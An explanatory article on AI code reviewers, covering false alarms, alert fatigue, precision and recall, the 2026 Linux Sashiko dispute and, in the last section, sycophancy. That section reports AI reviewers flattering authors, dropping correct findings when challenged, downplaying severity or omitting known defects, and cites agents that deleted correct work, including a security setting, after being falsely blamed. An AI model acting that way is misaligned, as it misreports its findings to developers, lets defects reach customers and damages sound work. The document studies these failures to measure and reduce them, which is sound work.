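# Flattery and Alert Fatigue in AI Code Review

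## How code review works and how a reviewer can be wrong

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program before it is added. Software teams have done this in some form since the 1970s, and for most of that time all the reviewers were people. In the 2020s, companies began to sell AI reviewers, which use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to read a proposed change and post comments on it.

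An AI reviewer can fail in two opposite ways. It can flatter the author, which the research literature calls sycophancy, by reviewing the code more favourably than it warrants because of what the author wants or believes. Flattery lets defects pass, meaning faults that make the code behave wrongly rather than matters of style or taste. The reviewer can also raise so many wrong or trivial objections that developers stop paying attention to its comments, which is called alert fatigue.

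### From submission to merge

Programmers on a team usually work on separate copies of the shared code, called branches. When a change is ready, its author opens a pull request. GitHub, a website where many teams keep their code, defines this in *About pull requests* as a proposal to merge the changes from one branch into another. The pull request's page shows the "diff", a list of the lines the author added and removed. Automated checks build the software and run its tests. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who comment on particular lines. The author replies or revises the code, and this continues until somebody merges the change or closes the request.

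A reviewer on GitHub submits a comment, an approval, or a request for changes, according to GitHub's *Pull request reviews*. A team can require approval before merging, but many never do or do so only sometimes. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that about 14% of merged pull requests by human authors in a sample of public projects had no human review.

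Programmers review code to find defects, but also to improve the code and share knowledge. For *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) watched and interviewed 17 developers at Microsoft, surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers, and sorted 570 review comments by subject. Finding defects was the main motive for 44% of the programmers. Another 39% put code improvement first, which meant making code easier to read and maintain without affecting whether it works. Only 8% put sharing knowledge first, although nearly every developer mentioned it in the interviews.

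The comments did not match these motives. Code improvements made up 29% of them and defects 14%, and most of the defect comments concerned small logic errors. Bacchelli and Bird's explanation is that finding defects requires a deeper understanding of the change than any other purpose of review, while anyone can comment on formatting. Even before AI code review, one senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting and miss security problems in the same code.

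AI has changed the division of labour in code review. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed developers at a large software company where AI tools are common. Of the 322 who answered questions about their own reviewing, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent. Some interviewees said they could leave low-level faults to the AI reviewer. This is sensible if the AI reviewer finds those faults, but if it misses them, there may be nobody else looking for them.

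### A payment that can happen twice

Suppose that a shop charges its customers' cards through a payment company, and that a developer opens a pull request containing this function, a named block of instructions:

```
def pay(card, data2):
    for attempt in range(3):
        try:
            return charge(card, data2)
        except Timeout:
            sleep(2 ** attempt)
    raise PaymentFailed()
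```

The function receives a card and an amount of money, which the author has unhelpfully named `data2`. It sends the payment company a request to charge the card and waits for a response. If none arrives in time (a timeout), it pauses and tries again. After three attempts, it stops and reports a failure.

The defect is that `pay` treats a timeout as a failed charge and tries again. Leach points out in *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency*, written for the payment company Stripe, that a network call can succeed even if the connection breaks before the reply arrives. The customer has then already paid, and the retry charges the card a second time. The standard fix is an "idempotency key", a unique number that the shop generates once for each purchase and sends with every attempt. When the payment company receives the same number twice, it returns the result of the first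 charge instead of making another. Neither `pay` nor the `charge` function it calls, which is in another file, sends such a number.

The name `data2` is a much smaller problem. `amount` would be better, but the program runs the same either way, and many developers would call a comment about it a nitpick, meaning it is correct but too minor to be worth the reader's time.

### Fixed rules and language models

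Static analysers, which search code for defects by fixed rules or proofs without running it, are much older than language models. Gnieciak and Szandala (2025) explain in *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* that these programs match code against known patterns of error and trace how data moves through it. For example, a static analyser can follow text that a visitor types into a web form into a database command, and warn that an attacker could insert commands of their own. But it will usually do so only if someone has written a rule for that pattern. An AI reviewer relies instead on patterns that the model learned in training, and on whatever information about the project it receives with the change.

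Retries are a good test of the difference, because they have no standard form. Stoica, Sethi and colleagues (2024), in *If At First You Don’t Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?*, studied 70 reports of retry faults in popular open-source systems. In 45% of the cases the retry was not even a simple loop, and the clearest signs of one were comments, log messages, error codes and the names of variables. One of their rules looked for a loop that starts over after an error and has the word "retry" somewhere in it. It would pass over `pay`, where the word does not occur. They therefore also gave whole files to GPT-4, a language model of the time, and asked it in plain English whether the code retried anything. (If names are evidence, a bad one is not quite harmless, which the author of `data2` might bear in mind.)

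Because of this flexibility, a language model often gives different reports on the same code, whereas a rule-based analyser normally gives the same one every time. *VeeReview* (2026) had a model score 19 pull requests three times each under identical conditions. The overall score was the same all three times for only 5 of them, and for 10 it moved by at least a full point. The sample is small, and the model was grading pull requests, not writing comments on them. But actual reviews seem to vary too. When *SWR-Bench* (2025) ran one model five times on the same changes, the model found only 27 of the known issues in all five runs. A single run in which an AI reviewer reports no problems is therefore fairly weak evidence that the code is sound.

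### From context to comment

Most AI reviewers follow roughly the same steps, as described in *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan et al., 2026). They gather context, have a language model look for problems, filter or rank the results in some products, and post what remains. CodeRabbit has published an unusually full account of its own system, which had more than 200,000 installations by March 2026 according to *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (Lin, Liang et al., 2026). The account comes from the vendor, but it mostly agrees with the outline in Lin and colleagues' paper.

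The system first copies the whole codebase into an isolated environment and maps which parts depend on which. According to CodeRabbit's *Context engineering* (2025), it also fetches earlier pull requests, the team's own rules, and the written request that the change is supposed to fulfil. It runs static analysers too, more than 50 according to CodeRabbit's *The System Behind Every Review Comment*, so the AI reviewer now draws on the results of rule-based tools. For `pay`, the dependency map matters most, because whether a retry can charge the customer twice depends on what `charge` sends, which a reviewer that reads only the diff has to guess.

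A language model then drafts possible comments, and it can make things up at this stage. *OpenCodeReview* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI reviewer from the Chinese company Alibaba, reports that models make false claims and raise unsupported issues, and that the problem compounds as a model works through a long chain of steps.

Filtering defends against this. CodeRabbit's *Explainable reviews* (2026) describes separate verification agents that check the drafts against the team's guidelines and preferences before any developer sees them. Li and colleagues built a narrower filter. It receives the diff but none of the material that the drafting model collected, and it can only delete comments that the diff directly contradicts. They separated the filter from the drafting model because a model that criticises its own output tends to repeat the bias that produced the error.

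For `pay`, such a filter should delete a comment that the loop never ends, because the limit of three attempts is in the diff. It should keep a comment about the double charge, because nothing in the diff contradicts it. A stricter filter that required proof within the diff would delete the double-charge comment too, because the proof is in the other file. No filter can recover a defect that the drafting model missed.

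The surviving comments appear on the pull request, either beside the relevant lines or in a summary. Developers can reply to them, and CodeRabbit's system learns from the replies. If a developer asks for no more comments of a certain kind, the system takes that request into account in later reviews. Developers can use this to get rid of nuisance comments, but also correct warnings they don't like.

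### Four outcomes and two measures

A reviewer's job is to report defects and pass sound code. It can fail by missing a defect or by raising a false alarm, which means flagging a problem that does not exist. An imaginary reviewer reads 100 changes, 20 of which contain one defect each. It comments at most once per change, and only to allege a defect. When it comments on a defective change, it always identifies the actual defect.

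| | Change has a defect | Change is sound |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer comments | 12 reported | 18 false alarms |
| Reviewer is silent | 8 missed | 62 passed |

Precision is the share of a reviewer's comments that are correct, and recall is the share of existing defects that the reviewer reports. If a reviewer makes 30 comments on code with 20 defects, and 12 of those comments each correctly report a different defect, its precision is 40% (12 out of 30) and its recall is 60% (12 out of 20).

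Precision and recall are each easy to improve at the expense of the other. If the reviewer comments only when the evidence is strong, it might make 10 comments and be right in 8 of them, which doubles precision to 80% but lowers recall to 40%. If it objects to every change, recall rises to 100% but precision falls to 20%. A reviewer that never comments has a recall of zero but is still right about 80 of the 100 changes, so the overall share of correct verdicts is a poor measure when most code is sound.

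Precision is also much easier to measure than recall, because someone only has to check the comments. Stoica and colleagues checked all 191 problems that their tools reported and confirmed 109, a precision of 57%. They could not calculate recall, because nobody knows how many retry faults those systems contain. Measuring recall requires code whose defects someone has already listed. Gnieciak and Szandala compared three static analysers with three language models on ten small projects with 63 listed vulnerabilities. They used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only when both are high. The language models scored between 0.75 and 0.80 and the analysers between 0.26 and 0.55. The models scored higher because of their recall, and Gnieciak and Szandala describe the models' output as noisier. Ten small projects provide limited evidence, and newer models have since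 replaced all three that were tested.

### Four reviews of one function

Here are four reviews that `pay` might receive.

| Comment posted | Result |
|---|---|
| "Clean, readable retry logic. Good to merge." | Double charge missed |
| "`data2` is unclear. Consider `amount`." | Double charge missed; nitpick |
| "If the payment company never answers, this loop will run forever." | Double charge missed; false alarm |
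| "A timeout can follow a successful charge. Without an idempotency key, the retry may charge the customer twice." | Double charge reported |

The praise may be flattery, but a reviewer that never opened the file containing `charge` could post the same words without trying to please the author. Telling the two apart requires more than the text of the review. One would have to vary what the author seems to want and check whether the verdict changes too.

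The comment on the name is correct, so a reviewer that posted nothing else would have perfect precision but would let every double charge through. This assumes that precision is measured over all comments, not just those about defects.

The endless loop does not exist, but the mistake is believable because retries without a limit were a common fault in the systems that Stoica and colleagues studied. A careful developer will stop and check. The change does have a different defect, so a tally based only on whether the reviewer objected to a bad change would record the comment as a success. A fair count has to match each comment to a particular defect.

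Only the last review is of much use to the shop, and it is probably the one the author least wants to read on the afternoon of a release. Renaming a variable takes a minute, but preventing the double charge means generating a key before the loop starts, changing `charge` to send the key, and testing both. A team that wanted its developers to like the reviewer better could suppress comments like the one about the endless loop, which would make the reviewer more useful, or comments like the one about the double charge, which would make it less useful. Complaints might well fall in either case, and the team would have trouble telling the two apart until a customer noticed the second payment.

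## False alarms and alert fatigue

When developers complain about an AI reviewer, their team needs to know whether its comments were wrong or merely unwelcome. Research on static analysers is a good starting point, because programmers were ignoring those tools' warnings long before AI reviewers existed. But people in this field use "false positive" to mean several different things, so a 10% rate in one account may not be comparable to a 10% rate in another.

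### Three kinds of unwanted comment

In the strict sense, a false positive is a false alarm. The comment that `pay` will loop forever is a false positive regardless of how the author responds to it.

Google prefers to measure false alarms by what developers do. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) describes the company's system for showing static analysers' reports during code review, and defines an effective false positive as any report that the developer chooses not to act on. Google's later article, *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (2018), explains that this includes a report of a real fault if the developer does not understand it and does nothing. It excludes a wrong report that leads the developer to make the code more readable.

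Suppose the author of `pay` answers the double-charge comment with "a timeout means the charge failed" and merges the change. The comment was correct, but it counts as an effective false positive. If the author sees that the endless-loop comment is wrong but adds a note to the code saying that the loop stops after three attempts, that false alarm counts in the reviewer's favour.

A nitpick, such as the comment on the name `data2`, can never be a false alarm, and it is an effective false positive only if the author doesn't change the name. Many authors would change it, because doing so is quick. Google's measure can therefore favour a reviewer that posts easy nitpicks over one that reports serious defects that take a lot of work to fix. Acceptance rates for AI comments have the same weakness.

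Effective false positives measure annoyance reasonably well, though they are a poor measure of correctness. A report that the developer sees no use for takes up time and may make the next report less welcome, even if it was right.

Programmers sometimes mistake a correct warning for a false alarm because it is poorly worded. One Google check warned programmers that they were passing too many values to a function that fills in placeholders in text. The function recognised only one kind of placeholder, and the programmers had used others. About once a week, someone reported the warning as mistaken, though it was correct every time. The reports stopped when the team rewrote the message to say which kind of placeholder the function accepts. A comment on `pay` that says only "add an idempotency key" might also be mistaken for a false alarm, because it does not explain how a customer could pay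 twice.

### What static analysers taught their makers

The best-known figures come from Coverity, a company that began selling a static analyser in 2002. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) report that a false positive rate above 30% easily leads people to ignore the tool and miss real defects among the false ones. Coverity aimed for less than 20% in its "stable" checkers (a checker is the part of an analyser that looks for one kind of fault). When it had to choose, it usually preferred raising fewer false alarms to finding more defects. These are rules of thumb from a company with about 700 customers, and Bessey and colleagues do not explain how they measured the rates.

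Bessey and colleagues' account of how trust breaks down is more useful than the thresholds. Users tended to label any report they did not understand as false. One programmer argued heatedly that C lets a program write one position past the end of an array, which it does not. Each mislabelled report lowers users' trust in the tool, which makes them quicker to dismiss the next complicated report. The team had first hoped to eliminate false positives with better technology, but gave up that hope because even correct reports could start this cycle.

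Coverity responded by dropping some analyses. For many years it had no checkers for concurrency errors, which depend on the order in which parts of a program happen to run. These errors were hard to explain to users, though not especially hard to find. The double charge is also hard to explain, because the author of `pay` has to imagine a reply that gets lost after the charge has succeeded.

In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week reviewing 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a static analyser for Java. They filed bug reports for 44% of the warnings but fixed only 16%. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough to fix. Google then posted FindBugs warnings in code review but stopped in 2011, partly because effective false positives had made users lose confidence in the tool.

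Tricorder, the replacement, has stricter rules. A check that appears in code review must produce less than 10% effective false positives, and a check that stops a program from compiling must produce none. The 2018 article admits in a footnote that its first author initially chose the 10% "somewhat arbitrarily", although it seems to have suited developers. (The 2015 paper adds that 10% matches Coverity's threshold. Coverity's own article gives 20%.)

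To enforce the limit, Google counts clicks. A developer can mark a report as "not useful", a reviewer can ask the author to "please fix" it, and the author can apply a suggested fix with a button. Sadowski and colleagues calculate for each analyser:

not-useful rate = not useful ÷ (not useful + please fix + apply fix)

Google puts an analyser on probation if its rate reaches 10% and may switch it off if the rate exceeds 25%. In late 2014, the rate across all analysers was typically around 5%.

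This formula leaves out every report that nobody clicks on. If an analyser shows developers 1,000 reports and they fix 91, mark 9 as not useful and ignore the other 900, its not-useful rate is 9%, which passes. By Google's definition, however, 909 of the reports, or about 91%, are effective false positives. Real developers often fix things without clicking, so the true gap between the two rates would be smaller, and Sadowski and colleagues acknowledge that clicks are an imperfect measure. They also say that they cannot tell how many reports developers look at. This is a serious gap in the evidence on alert fatigue, because developers who have stopped reading reports don't click on them.

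Whether developers act on a report depends on how it is delivered as well as how accurate it is. In *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues (2019) describe two ways of delivering reports from Infer, the company's static analyser. At first they ran it every night on the whole Android codebase and assigned 20 to 30 of its reports to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. They believed that fewer than 20% were false, but the developers fixed almost none. They then had Infer comment on new changes during code review, using the same analysis with the same false positive rate, and developers fixed over 70% of the reports.

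Facebook's developers gave two explanations. A report that arrives during review concerns code the developer is already thinking about, whereas a report from a nightly list interrupts other work. A report during review is also more likely to reach the right person, since the author of a change usually knows more about its faults than someone who inherited the file. The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and the two sets of reports probably differed in importance, because the faults that remain in old code after testing and use tend to matter less. Google saw a similar contrast when it surveyed developers about faults that its compiler checks flagged. They called 74% of those flagged during compiling "real problems", but only 21% of those found in checked-in code.

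AI reviewers that comment on pull requests already give feedback at the better time. That timing alone is not a reason to expect a 70% fix rate, but a team that moved the comments to a weekly report would probably regret it.

Interviews and surveys suggest that developers' tolerance for false positives depends on more than the false positive rate. *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) interviewed 20 developers about the tools they had used. Fourteen complained about the output, and some of them thought that better presentation would make false positives and long lists of warnings less of a burden. Nineteen said that many tools do not explain enough about what is wrong, why it matters or what to do instead. The sample is small, and 16 of the 20 worked for one company. *What Developers Want and Need from Program Analysis*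 (Christakis and Bird, 2016) surveyed developers at Microsoft and recommended that analysers keep false positives to no more than 15–20%. That is close to Coverity's target, although what developers say they would accept in a survey may differ from what they put up with at work.

The acceptable rate of false positives also depends on how much harm a fault could do. Distefano and colleagues accept more false positives for faults that could expose users' private data than for faults that could crash an app, and more for crashes than for matters of style. They also send security reports to dedicated specialists. A payments team might reasonably accept more false positives in warnings about double charges. A single limit for all comments would either allow too many dubious comments about naming or suppress too many warnings about payment errors.

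Finally, the proportion of false alarms in a list of warnings rises as developers work through it. Chou's *False positives over time* (2005), a one-page paper by a co-founder of Coverity, observes that developers fix the real defects and leave the false alarms. Suppose an analyser reports 100 problems, 80 of them real, and developers fix all 80. A month later it finds 10 new problems, 8 of them real. The list now holds 30 reports, and only 8 of them, or 27%, are real, although 80% of the new reports are. An AI reviewer that looks only at new changes largely avoids this, unless it repeats rejected comments each time the author revises the pull request.

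### Discounting and overload

A developer may have good reason to ignore an AI reviewer even without the tiredness that the term "alert fatigue" suggests. If most of the reviewer's comments have been wrong, the next one probably is too, so it is reasonable to discount it. Let *p* be the chance that a comment is right, *v* the time that a correct comment saves, and *c* the time it takes to check one. Checking is worthwhile if *p* × *v* is greater than *c*. If a check takes 10 minutes and a correct comment saves two hours, the developer should check as long as more than one comment in 12 is right. A nitpick that saves one minute is never worth a 10-minute check.

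Discounting can explain why first impressions matter so much. Bessey and colleagues found that people tend to dismiss a tool if roughly the first three reports are false. Laplace's rule of succession gives a simple estimate of the chance that the next comment is right: add one to the number of correct comments so far and divide by the total number of comments plus two. If the first three comments are all wrong, the estimate is 20%. For a developer who has already seen 50 comments, 40 of them correct, three more wrong ones lower the estimate only from 79% to 75%.

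Developers who stop reading an AI reviewer's comments may also be hard to win back, because they won't notice if the comments improve. One developer told Newman and colleagues that the first versions of the company's review bot were so noisy that people were going to ignore it.

The other explanation is overload. A developer with 40 comments and half an hour will skip some of them even if every one is correct. Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021) describes engineers with hundreds of automatically generated tasks waiting, where an important signal could easily get lost. A related idea is habituation, in which people respond less to a warning because they have seen it many times, whether or not it was right.

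The remedy depends on why developers ignore comments. If false alarms have made them trust the reviewer less, the team should remove the false alarms and can keep correct comments, which do no harm. If they have too many comments to read, removing 10 correct nitpicks helps as much as removing 10 false alarms.

Most of the experimental evidence comes from other kinds of work. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a main task and an alarm to respond to at the same time. About nine in ten responded at roughly the rate at which the alarms were true. This "cry-wolf effect" supports the idea that people discount alarms according to their reliability, but matching the rate is not an ideal strategy. If half of the alarms are true and someone answers half of them, they will ignore about half of the true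 ones unless they have some way to tell them apart from the false ones.

The effect does not always appear in real work. *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, about 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They could see the aircraft on their own displays and often acted before the warning came. Developers can also check the code themselves, so an experienced one may be able to dismiss the endless-loop comment and still take the double-charge comment seriously, but one who doesn't know how payments work lacks that advantage.

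Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system gives a warning, from reliance, which is assuming that all is well when it gives none. In code review, a compliant developer checks the code flagged by a comment, and a reliant one does not look for defects where the reviewer posted nothing. One might expect false alarms to reduce only compliance, and misses to reduce only reliance.

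*On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2007) tested this with 32 students, who followed a target on a screen and watched for faults in a simulated system with the help of an imperfect automatic aid. An aid that missed faults seemed to reduce only reliance. An aid that raised false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, and it harmed overall performance more. This supports discounting, but of a cruder kind than the formula above, because people who had learned to doubt the aid's warnings also came to doubt its silence. That second doubt might be useful in code review, since a developer who doesn't trust the reviewer's silence will look for the double charge personally, if there is time.

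The best evidence for overload comes from medicine. *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System* (Ancker et al., 2017) compared overload with habituation, using three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians whose software reminded them about recommended care. With each additional reminder in a visit, their likelihood of accepting one fell by 30%. It also fell by 10% for every five-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient. The total number of patients made no difference, and responses to newly introduced reminders did not show the decline over time that habituation would predict. The study was observational, and a visit that produces many reminders is probably difficult in other ways. Still, the results suggest that a team should worry more about repetition and the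 number of comments on each pull request than about how long its developers have been using the reviewer.

No published study has yet shown either mechanism directly in code review. The closest, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), followed 400 people as they reviewed code written by AI agents. The reviewers approved 30.5% of the changes in the first half of their reviews and 36.6% in the second. They may have become careless or learned which changes to trust, or the agents may have improved. Their written comments did not become less informative on any of four measures. The evidence is also indirect because the reviewers were judging AI-written code, whereas alert fatigue concerns people reading AI-written comments.

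In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 42% of the developers who answered said they ran into nitpicks from AI reviewers at least half the time, 39% into too many comments, and 35% into inaccurate ones. Yet only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments, and 89% said they checked whether the comments were valid. People may overstate their own diligence. When asked about others, 45% said code authors failed to engage with AI comments at least half the time. But an author who does not reply may still have read the comment, and may be ignoring it because it is wrong, because there are 30 others, or because of a deadline. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the accuracy and the number of comments independently and record which ones developers opened.

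### An invented comparison

Made-up numbers can illustrate the harm false alarms might do. Two AI reviewers examine the same code. Reviewer A posts 100 comments, 20 of which report real defects, and Reviewer B posts 25, 15 of which do. In this example, developers read 30% of A's comments and 90% of B's, without knowing in advance which ones are right.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Comments posted | 100 | 25 |
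| Real defects reported | 20 | 15 |
| Precision | 20% | 60% |
| Share of comments read | 30% | 90% |
| Real defects that developers see | 6 | about 13 |

Reviewer A finds more defects, but developers see more than twice as many of the defects B finds. B's readers also spend less time on each defect because they read fewer than two comments for every real one they see, compared with five for A's readers.

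The result depends on the reading rates, which are assumptions. No study has measured how much more developers read when precision rises from 20% to 60%. If they read 30% of the comments from both reviewers, they would see six real defects from A and four or five from B. A would catch up with B if developers read about two-thirds of A's comments or could pick out the serious ones at a glance.

It is also not enough for A to post fewer comments. Suppose its makers delete 75 of its 100 comments at random, and developers read 90% of the rest. The remaining 25 comments contain about five real defects, and developers see four or five of them, fewer than before. B does better because most of the comments it leaves out are false alarms. If it instead left out the comments developers find hardest to believe, as Coverity did with concurrency errors, its reviews might look just as tidy but be much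 less useful.

### The dispute over Sashiko

Many of these questions came up in the spring of 2026, when Linux developers argued about Sashiko, an AI that reviews changes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Kernel developers email proposed changes, called patches, to public mailing lists, where the maintainers responsible for each part of the kernel review them. On 17 March, Roman Gushchin of Google announced in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)* (2026) that Sashiko was reviewing every patch sent to the main list. It used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro model with instructions written for the kernel, and Google paid for the computing.

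Gushchin had tested Sashiko on 1,000 recent bugs that developers had found and fixed after the faulty patches were already in the kernel. It found 53% of them, according to *The Sashiko patch-review system* (2026) on LWN, a news site that covers Linux development. That recall is impressive because, as Gushchin pointed out, human reviewers had missed all of these bugs, but recall doesn't measure false alarms. Sashiko's developers gave only a rough estimate of those. In the news report *Sashiko: AI code review system for the Linux kernel*, they put false positives "well within 20 percent range", based on limited manual checks, and said most of them fell in a grey zone.

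Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory management, then proposed requiring authors to respond to Sashiko's comments on their patches. Other maintainers, particularly Lorenzo Stoakes, objected, according to LWN's *The role of LLMs in patch review* (2026). Such a rule would change the problem of alert fatigue, because authors could no longer skip the comments and would have to answer every false alarm. In *Re: Introduce Sashiko*, a reply to the announcement, one developer had already said that the false positive rate needed to come down a fair bit before Sashiko emailed its reviews to the memory-management developers.

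Part of the disagreement was about how to count hits. Exelbierd (2026), in *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?*, reports that Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on actual bugs, and that Stoakes replied that this was per review, not per comment. The difference can be large. If ten reviews have five comments each, and six of the reviews have one correct comment while the other four have none, the hit rate is 60% per review but 12% per comment (6 of 50). The per-comment rate matters more to a code author who has to answer every comment.

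Exelbierd, who works on Linux at Microsoft, also wondered whether Sashiko was reporting bugs to authors who had not created them. The model is instructed to read the surrounding code as well as the patch, so it may find old bugs nearby. According to LWN's summary of his post, most of its reviews had no comments about code outside the patch, but those that had any often had several. Such a comment can be correct and still annoy an author who only touched the file. Facebook's nightly reports had the same problem, because nobody in particular felt that the bugs were theirs.

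LWN's readers continued the argument in the comments. pbonzini (2026), in *Everyone insane or what?*, wrote that most developers he had asked found the false positive rate acceptable. He pointed out that human reviewers raise false positives too, but people call them questions. Another reader, pm215, answered that a human reviewer at least learns something from the reply, whereas a false positive from a tool is "pure loss". pbonzini disagreed, citing a case where Sashiko warned about something that could not currently happen but might deserve an explanatory note in the code. By Google's definition, a false alarm that leads to such a note is not an effective false positive. pm215's point still holds, because somebody has to spend time finding out that the warning is wrong before deciding whether the code needs a note.

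pbonzini did draw one practical distinction. He thought Sashiko's reports worth reading for authors of complex changes, but not yet for maintainers. On one of his own sets of patches it had found six things worth changing, including a few small bugs. An author who reads a false alarm loses some time on their own patch, while a maintainer who reads everyone's false alarms loses time that the whole subsystem needs. This seems a better arrangement than forcing maintainers to read everything or discarding the reviews, although it depends on authors who know enough to recognise a false alarm.

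In *False positive identification rate* (2026), the LWN reader iabervon questioned the usual assumption that false alarms only waste time. If developers believe a wrong comment and change correct code, they may add a bug. A reviewer could catch half of the existing bugs and still make the code worse if it led developers to introduce twice as many. Paf, who uses Sashiko, replied that this was fair in the abstract but overblown. He had yet to see a firm bug report from Sashiko turn out to be wrong, although its more tentative comments were less reliable.

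Neither of them had counted such bugs, but the danger is real. calvinowens (2026), in *Neat*, wrote that Sashiko had correctly found a problem in his code, but that he had then let its proposed solutions confuse him. One developer interviewed by Newman and colleagues had seen people introduce problems by following plausible but senseless AI comments. *ConceptRM* (2026), a paper on filtering AI review comments, warns that language models often make false claims in an authoritative tone, which junior developers may accept blindly and senior developers have to work to disprove.

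The developer who wrote `pay` could easily accept such a comment. Suppose the reviewer writes, "Three attempts may not be enough. If the payment company is slow, the customer will never be charged. Consider five." The comment sounds careful and the change takes a few seconds, but it repeats the original code's mistake of assuming that a timeout means a failed charge. A customer who could have been charged three times can now be charged five times. A developer who had stopped reading the reviewer's comments would not have made the change. The developers most at risk are those who have learned to trust the reviewer, so each false alarm is more dangerous when the reviewer raises few of them.

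## Flattery in code review

A reviewer that praises `pay` may be flattering the author, or it may have missed the problem. A team can measure how much a reviewer flatters by sending it the same code with different messages from the author.

### Same code, different message

Suppose a team sends `pay` to an AI reviewer 100 times with the message "Please review this change", and 80 of the reviews report the double charge. It then sends the same code another 100 times with the message "I've checked this carefully and it's ready to merge", and only 50 of the reviews report it. The second message contains almost no information about how the code behaves, so it should have very little effect. The size of the effect measures the flattery:

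flattery = share of reviews reporting the defect after a neutral message − share reporting it after a confident message

In this example, the share of reviews that catch the defect falls from 80% to 50% after the confident message, a drop of 30 percentage points. The team needs many reviews because an AI reviewer's reports vary even when nothing has changed. For the same reason, the test can't show that any particular review was flattery. Of the 50 reviews that missed the defect after the confident message, about 20 would probably have missed it anyway.

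An author's message can also cause a false alarm. If the author writes "I'm worried about this loop", the reviewer may invent a fault to match. Researchers call this sycophancy too, but it differs from flattery, which makes the review too favourable.

A reviewer that praises everybody's code equally will pass this test, because its verdict never changes. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing 11 language models with people who had answered the same requests for personal advice. The models accepted the user's framing in 88% of cases, and the people did so in 60%. Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on both sides of 1,591 quarrels from an internet forum, using a model to write the other party's version. On average, the models told both parties that they were not in the wrong in 48% of the quarrels. An AI reviewer would do much the same if it told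 the programmer who wrote `pay` that the retry was safe and agreed with a worried colleague that it wasn't.

### How a reviewer flatters

Flattery can begin when a reviewer accepts the author's description of the change. An author who writes "Retries failed charges so that customers don't have to" is assuming that a timeout means a failed charge. A reviewer that accepts this will discuss how many retries there should be and won't point out that the first charge may have gone through. When Cheng and colleagues gave models 3,777 statements that rested on a questionable assumption, the models left the assumption unchallenged 86% of the time.

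A reviewer may also report the double charge, then withdraw the comment because the author objects, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new. Researchers have concentrated on this kind of giving in. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers and found that 44 dealt with models openly siding with a user's error on questions with a checkable answer.

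Understating a defect's severity is a less noticeable form of flattery. The comment "Consider adding an idempotency key at some point" reports the missing key, but a busy author will leave it for later. A tally of reported defects would count this comment as a success, so a team that wants to catch this form of flattery also has to record severity ratings.

Silence about a known problem is even harder to detect. The drafting model may find a bug that charges customers twice, but the final review may leave it out. To someone reading only the review, this looks the same as if the model had missed the bug. Only the system's internal drafts, if the vendor keeps them, would show the difference. In a milder version, the review opens with "looks good" and buries the serious problem among small edits. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026), a test of how models behave in long conversations,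 counts this as a failure even though anyone who reads the whole review will find the objection.

An AI reviewer can give unearned praise and still reach a correct verdict. The comment "An elegant solution, though it can charge the customer twice" reports the defect, and the compliment does little harm. Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers could adjust a model's tendency to praise separately from its tendency to agree. A team that notices less flattery should therefore not assume that the reviewer has become less likely to abandon a finding when challenged.

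### Ignorance, tact and deference

A reviewer that doesn't understand payments will miss a double charge whatever the code's author writes. This can be separated from flattery by looking only at cases the model gets right without pressure. *The Yes-Bias in LLM Reasoning* did something similar with mathematics problems that had no valid solution because they contained a contradiction. GPT-5.2 behaved sycophantically on 36% of all the problems, but on 70% of those it was competent to handle. Counting all failures together can therefore hide how readily a model goes along with a mistake it is able to spot.

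Models can find the right evidence and still act against it, which is another sign that ignorance isn't the explanation. In *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) let AI agents (models that can run programs and change files) finish a task correctly, then falsely blamed their work for a fault. In one case, a manager blamed a website's security certificate setting. The agent noted that deleting the setting would cut off encrypted connections to the site, but deleted it anyway. Depending on the model, the agents damaged correct work in up to 60% of runs, and the stronger models often did so after finding evidence that supported the work.

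Tact changes how a reviewer words a finding, but not its substance or severity. A tactful reviewer might write, "The loop is easy to follow, but it can charge a customer twice, so please fix that before merging." Pulipaka and colleagues scored flattery and coldness separately in 2026 models, using simulated users who kept pressing for the answer they wanted. Instructing Gemini 3.8 Flash to put accuracy first reduced its flattery failures from 64% of conversations to 7%, but raised its coldness failures, in which it didn't properly acknowledge people's feelings, from 5.5% to 42%. Instructions that asked for both accuracy and warmth brought flattery down to 25% with almost no coldness. Pulipaka and colleagues had tuned those instructions to their own scoring rules, so the result shows only that a model can become less flattering without becoming cold. Code authors probably need less comforting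 than people with family troubles, but they have to keep working with the reviewer.

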